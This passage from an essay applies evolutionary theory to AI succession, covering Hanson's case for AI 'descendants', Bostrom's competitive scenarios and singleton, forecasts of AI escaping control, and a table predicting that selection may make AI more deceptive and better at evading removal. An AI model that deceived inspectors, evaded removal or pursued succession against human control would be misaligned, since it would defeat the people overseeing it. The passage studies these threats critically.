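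These ideas are hard to test, because a sky full of minds we cannot detect would look the same as an empty one. But they do expose Dick and Kurzweil's shared assumption that whatever process replaces biological evolution will be permanent. An AI lineage that still varied and competed could suffer the same losses and reversals as any other lineage, and an intelligent tool could evolve into a simple one if simple ones spread faster.

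### From "next stage" to "better stage"

The phrase "next stage" sounds like praise, and some people treat it as a reason to welcome AI successors. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", the computer scientist Richard Sutton presented succession as inevitable and urged people to prepare for it without fear. The economist Robin Hanson made a more explicitly Darwinian case the same year, in a passage that Ćirković (2026) quotes in *The penalty of Adams*. He says that future AIs of human ability will be our descendants rather than competing aliens. Natural selection favours instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones, so he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight them for being strange.

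This argument depends heavily on what "descendants" means. Our instincts evolved because they helped copies of our genes spread, and AI systems carry none. By Hamilton's rule, a gene that made people give their own children's resources to an AI would tend to disappear. Hanson can answer that AI systems inherit our culture, but then the theory has to count cultural copies, and selection would favour whatever spreads, including ideas that do people no good. In either case, a "mistake" by the standard of selection need not be a mistake in any other sense. People who adopt a child or decide to have none may leave fewer copies of their genes without being wrong to do so.

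Ćirković agrees with Hanson and adds that a next stage does not require the end of earlier ones. Simple cells continued to thrive after complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. This is a good correction to the assumption that a more advanced form must be the sole survivor. He also dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense", but his examples don't support that dismissal, because they show only that old and new forms can coexist. The mammoths and giant sloths that lived alongside a new kind of hunter did not survive, and whether our case resembles theirs depends on resources and control, not on the order in which things evolved.

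Even if Hanson were right about what selection favours, that would not settle what people should do. Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather and Darwin's best-known defender, explained why in an 1893 lecture at Oxford called "Evolution and Ethics". He objected that people confuse the "fittest" with the best, although fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and nobody would call that an improvement on a forest. An AI that spreads because copying it takes few resources would be fitter in the same sense.

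Huxley also argued against basing morality on our evolved feelings. Sympathy evolved, but so did the impulses of the thief and the murderer, who follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. We need a standard from outside evolution to prefer one set of impulses to the other. Huxley added that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" of struggle, not by imitating it. That is perhaps too sweeping, since selection also produced much of the cooperation he admired, but his objection to deriving a standard from evolution doesn't depend on that claim.

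Julian Huxley gave the same annual lecture fifty years later and tried to bring evolution and ethics closer together. He had already argued in *Evolution* that the past direction of progress could guide people's choice of purpose, and that if people did not continue that progress, they would drop out of its main line, like the sea urchin. This warning gives people a reason to continue only if they want to stay in the main line. Since Julian held that people make their own purposes, staying in it must itself be a purpose they choose.

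His grandfather's argument does not show that succession would be bad. Evolution also produced our urge to protect our own kind, so merely having that urge can't justify resisting a successor, just as a successor's success couldn't justify giving way to it.

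## How far ahead evolutionary theory can predict

Plant and animal breeders predict evolution for a living. A dairy farmer choosing a bull wants to know how much milk its daughters will give, and breeders have a short formula for such questions, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection differential, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of their own generation. *h*² is the heritability of the trait, and *R*, the response, is how far the average rises in the next generation. Suppose the ears of a maize crop average 20 centimetres, and a farmer breeds only from plants whose ears average 22. If the heritability is 0.4, the next crop will average 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 20.8 centimetres. The average rises by less than 2 centimetres because some of the chosen plants had longer ears only because they grew in better soil, which their seeds do not inherit.

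The Price equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but the breeder's equation makes prediction possible by estimating the transmission term in advance. In the maize, selection adds 2 centimetres and transmission takes away 1.2. The farmer can know the 1.2 beforehand if the heritability from earlier crops still holds. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) derives the breeder's equation from Price's and states its most demanding assumption, that the trait itself causes the differences in reproduction. This is reasonable when a farmer picks plants by ear length, but it often fails in nature. Among 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, heavier ones were more likely to survive, but Hajduk and colleagues found no sign that genes for heaviness improved survival.

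Even in one generation, males and females can each change in the opposite direction from the selection on their own sex. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, uses measurements of bristle number in fruit flies, where sons resembled their fathers much less than daughters did. If a breeder chooses fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer, daughters should gain 0.40 × 2 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.48 bristles, while sons should lose 0.13.

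### Why the forecast goes out of date

If the farmer repeats the selection and heritability stays at 0.4, the ears grow by 8 centimetres in ten generations and by 80 in a hundred, which would make them a metre long. If each round instead uses up some genetic variation and cuts heritability by a tenth, the gain is 5.2 centimetres in ten generations and never exceeds 8. The two forecasts differ by less than a millimetre after two generations, so the farmer could hardly tell from the early crops which one is right.

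Strictly speaking, predicting beyond the first generation requires knowing the effect and frequency of every relevant gene. Breeders avoid this by assuming that infinitely many genes each have a negligible effect, so that selection barely changes the variation. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls this assumption biologically unrealistic but notes that it has worked well in dairy breeding for decades. In mice, predictions based on it were very accurate for changes in body fat but rather poor for changes in appetite.

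Variation can also last longer than expected, at least when the goals of selection stay the same. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for high and low protein in 1896, starting from plants with 8 to 12 per cent, and kept those two goals for a century. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* reports that after 100 generations one line had 32 per cent protein and the other had 4.

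Wild populations have no breeder to keep the goal fixed. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, studied ten years of data on snow voles in the Alps. Heavier voles survived better and had more young, so the breeder's equation predicted a genetic gain of 0.17 grams a year. The main estimate of the actual genetic change was a loss of 0.29 grams a year. A second method found a smaller decline that could be due to chance, so neither estimate supports the predicted increase. Good conditions, such as plentiful food, had apparently made some voles both heavy and successful, whatever their genes. Young voles with genes for a small adult size may also have been more likely to finish growing before the snow came, though that explanation is partly conjecture.

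Migration can also make forecasts less accurate. Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change in a wild bird population*, analysed 44 years of clutch sizes among great tits on a Dutch island. About 3 per cent of the selection on clutch size turned into genetic change from year to year, compared with the 11 per cent expected from heritability. When they left out newly arrived immigrants, the figure rose to 8 per cent. The margins of error are wide, but the finding is relevant to technology, where lineages are even more open to outside influence. A forecast for one company's AI models could go wrong in the same way if it ignored what the engineers borrow from rivals.

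Selection on one trait can also cancel selection on another. Suppose long legs help deer escape wolves, but heavy deer starve in winter, and many of the same genes affect both traits. Let selection favour leg length with a strength of 0.5 and oppose weight with a strength of 0.6. If the genetic variance in leg length is 1 and its genetic covariance with weight is 0.8, the change in leg length per generation is

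1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.02

Legs lengthen by only 0.02, even though selection favors longer ones. If the covariance between leg length and the other trait later falls to 0.4, the same selection lengthens legs by 0.26, thirteen times as much. Forecasting far ahead therefore requires predicting how the relations between traits will change, as well as the traits themselves.

Over very long periods, simple models tend to predict too much change. *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* notes that steady selection in one direction, or drift alone, would make species diverge far more than they have. Fruit-fly wings vary genetically in every dimension researchers have measured, yet their shape is much the same across the whole family, probably because selection keeps removing flies with unusual wings.

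### Gould's tape and the citrate eaters

The breeder's equation applies to existing traits and cannot predict which new ones will appear. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result because each outcome depends on everything that came before it, a dependence he called contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains one way this can happen. Some mutations help only organisms that already carry certain others, so an early chance mutation can affect which later ones are beneficial.

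The population in Lenski's experiment that began to eat citrate is the best-known test of this idea. The citrate was there by accident. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1950 recipe for a growth medium, in which extra citrate made penicillin deadlier to unwanted cells. Later laboratories kept the recipe though they no longer needed the extra citrate, so Lenski's flasks contained about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. For some 31,000 generations, no population could use the citrate.

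Either the population got an extremely rare mutation by luck, or earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by thawing samples frozen at different times and letting them evolve again. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely, which favours the second explanation.

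The crucial mutation duplicated a piece of DNA, which switched on a gene for importing citrate when oxygen was present. Leon and colleagues inserted a version of it into older strains. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent and the strain in which it first succeeded about 2.4 per cent. Of 23 other samples, 11 did worse with it, five of them by more than 20 per cent. They concluded that early citrate users would have lost to bacteria with more useful mutations. Later, many lineages had changed in ways that made the mutation harmful. It could succeed only in a lineage where it was still useful and after competition had slowed.

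Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that this was due to contingency. They gave a different strain of *E. coli* only citrate to eat, and citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations. When they also supplied glucose but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, citrate users evolved in one or two weeks. They add that Lenski's strain has a broken gene, so it needs an extra mutation to make full use of citrate.

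Their experiments show that citrate use evolves easily in other conditions, but they do not explain why later samples of Lenski's strain were more likely to evolve it. Someone who supplied only citrate could have predicted that citrate users would appear within weeks. In Lenski's flasks, nobody could have predicted which population would produce them, or whether it would take one year or fifty. No other population has done so since.

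### Convergence and a single case

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, thinks Gould greatly exaggerated the role of accident. In his 2010 article *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he accepts that the citrate mutations arose by chance but considers this "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* can too, because they carry small loops of DNA called plasmids.

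Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, the evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia independently evolved burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. A single-celled parasite of marine worms has evolved to resemble a tapeworm. He concludes that evolution has surprisingly few workable options, and that something very like a human was inevitable.

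Because these cases are all successes, they show that some outcomes recur but not how often a similar outcome could have evolved and didn't. Conway Morris reports that, on current evidence, the merger that gave cells their mitochondria happened only once, although he suspects that traces of other mergers may have vanished. The convergent lineages also already had a lot in common. For example, the dinosaurs that took to the air already walked on two legs and had feathers or something like them.

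Gould and Conway Morris are partly describing different levels of detail. One can predict that some bacterium will evolve to eat citrate without knowing in which flask. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in the same bacteria. Likewise, if several groups are trying to build self-copying machines, it may be easier to predict that one will succeed than to predict which.

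Technological intelligence is harder to judge because it has evolved only once on Earth. Whether it arises on one inhabited planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it arose. We can therefore learn from our existence that the chance is above zero, but hardly anything about its size. Crows and apes provide some evidence that problem-solving evolves repeatedly, though neither has built a machine. The lack of a second technological species on Earth is also weak evidence about the odds, because the first may prevent another from evolving.

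We know of no species that has built its own successor, and of none that could have but decided not to. Palaeontologists could estimate extinction rates from many species, but for technological succession we have only one unfinished case.

### Forecasts that people can read

The breeder's equation works best when someone deliberately chooses the parents, so AI evolution should be easier to predict in a breeder scenario than in an ecosystem scenario. But the forecast then depends mostly on what the breeders will select for. When Pilgrim and colleagues changed only the payment rule in their arithmetic markets, agents built on the same model evolved in opposite directions. A new liability law, a rise in the price of electricity or a rival's product could similarly change how real AI systems evolve. Predicting which systems will spread therefore requires predicting laws, markets and design decisions.

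Fast reproduction shortens a forecast in calendar time. If the breeder's equation holds for ten generations, it covers fifty years for cattle with five-year generations, but only ten minutes for the RNA molecules that doubled every minute in Spiegelman's test tube. AI models have no fixed generation length, since a developer may release the next version after six weeks or two years. One redesign can also change the heritability of many traits at once.

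People and companies can read forecasts about AI and act on them, whereas snow voles cannot respond to forecasts about themselves. Suppose the chance that AI escapes human control is 40 per cent if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they act. Suppose also that they act only if experts announce a chance above 20 per cent. If the experts announce 40 per cent, governments act and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If they announce 10 per cent, governments do nothing and the chance stays at 40 per cent. No single figure the experts announce can match the resulting chance, even though the forecasts of 40 per cent without action and 10 per cent with it are both correct.

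The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist if people's response varies smoothly with what they read. Suppose the chance of an event is 40 per cent without precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts precautions that lower it by 0.6 points. A forecast of 25 per cent is then accurate, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. But to find that figure, the experts have to know how governments will react, which is a question for political science.

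A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If two companies each believe the other is certain to build a powerful successor, each has a reason to build one first. They might both wait if each expected the other to hold back. Persuading them that succession is inevitable may therefore make it more likely, even if the argument for inevitability was bad.

### Bostrom on competition and control

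In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what unrestrained competition could do to the things people value. He argued against the comforting idea that, since evolution produced us, it tends towards better forms of life.

Bostrom imagined a society of minds that run as software, including copies of human minds. Since they could be copied quickly, selection among them would not need thousands of years. In his first scenario, the minds become more efficient by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules for tasks such as arithmetic and language, made by specialised suppliers. The resulting economy might be extremely intelligent but contain nobody who is conscious. In the second scenario, the minds stay conscious, but those that give up play, love and art have more time for work, and so they spread.

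Bostrom suggested that art and humour may have evolved as displays of qualities that are hard to fake. Minds that could demonstrate their abilities more directly, for example by opening themselves to inspection, might not need such displays.

Bostrom called agents that still live in ways we value "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing. Suppose these agents spend a tenth of their surplus on living this way and therefore grow by 4.5 per cent a round, while their competitors grow by 5 per cent. The eudaemonic agents' share of the population then falls from half to 1 per cent in about 960 rounds. That takes nearly 29,000 years if a round is a human generation of thirty years, but less than three years if a round is a day. Bostrom distinguished such a shrinking share from disappearance.

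He proposed changing what competition rewards. In the example, a tax of just under half a per cent of the faster agents' resources each round would cancel their advantage. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, because untaxed fast agents that started as only 1 per cent of the population would make up half of it after the same 960 rounds.

Bostrom therefore argued that if unregulated evolution leads this way, global coordination may be the only way to stop it. He called a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level a "singleton". This could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or a shared moral code with effective means of enforcement. It would need to be in place before competitors spread beyond its reach, for instance into space.

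Probably no one could set this up. States have never agreed to anything so comprehensive, and each would benefit from letting the others pay the tax. Strict enforcement would also make evasion relatively more valuable, as it did for the lawbreaking agents. Bostrom's defenders could reply that a small leak takes hundreds of rounds to matter, so a government could find and close it in time. At one round a day, though, it would have less than three years.

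A singleton that worked could be worse than the competition it replaced. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that freer countries helped undermine the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, partly because people could compare their lives with those abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals and might last indefinitely. Someone would also have to decide which values to protect, and most governments of 1850 would have protected a world in which women could not vote.

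These dangers are a good reason to prefer narrower agreements where they are enough, such as a ban on releasing self-copying agents. But such a ban would not prevent Bostrom's second scenario, because competition among agents that people had allowed to be copied could also erode what people value.

### Sorting the predictions

Bostrom's argument is conditional, as are most of the useful predictions we can make from evolutionary theory. The table sorts predictions about AI by how much else we would need to know to make them.

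| Grade | Prediction | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory supports it if the condition holds | If some variants leave more copies and the copies keep the difference, those variants become more common | Copying has no strong bias in the other direction |
| Theory supports it if the condition holds | If developers select for a trait of known heritability, the next generation shifts by about *h*² × *S* | Clear parentage, little borrowing and a short horizon |
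| Theory supports it if the condition holds | If two traits share a heritable basis, selecting for one also tends to shift the other | A measured correlation that has not changed, and no opposing selection |
| Theory supports it if the condition holds | If removal is incomplete and the ability to evade it is heritable, the survivors get better at evading it | Enough variants survive long enough to reproduce |
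| Needs economics or engineering | AI systems will become more deceptive | Whether deception pays and how often inspectors notice it |
| Needs economics or engineering | Machines will reproduce without people | Whether they can make chips, supply energy and repair factories |
| Needs economics or engineering | AI will reduce the human population | Who owns land and energy, and how long AI needs people |
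| Needs economics or engineering | Competition will eliminate art and friendship | What they cost, and whether anyone changes the rewards |
| Theory cannot support it | A successor will take over by a given date | Selection and generation lengths that depend on decisions nobody has made yet |
| Theory cannot support it | One particular company's systems will prevail | Accidents of history, as with the twelve flasks |
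| Theory cannot support it | Machines are humanity's inevitable heirs | No completed case exists, and people can change the outcome |

Researchers could test the prediction about heritability now. Using the lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep, researchers could estimate how closely fine-tuned models resemble their parent models in some trait, such as answer length. They could then publish a forecast of the trait's average in the next generation and check whether the average moved by the predicted amount, or at least in the predicted direction.
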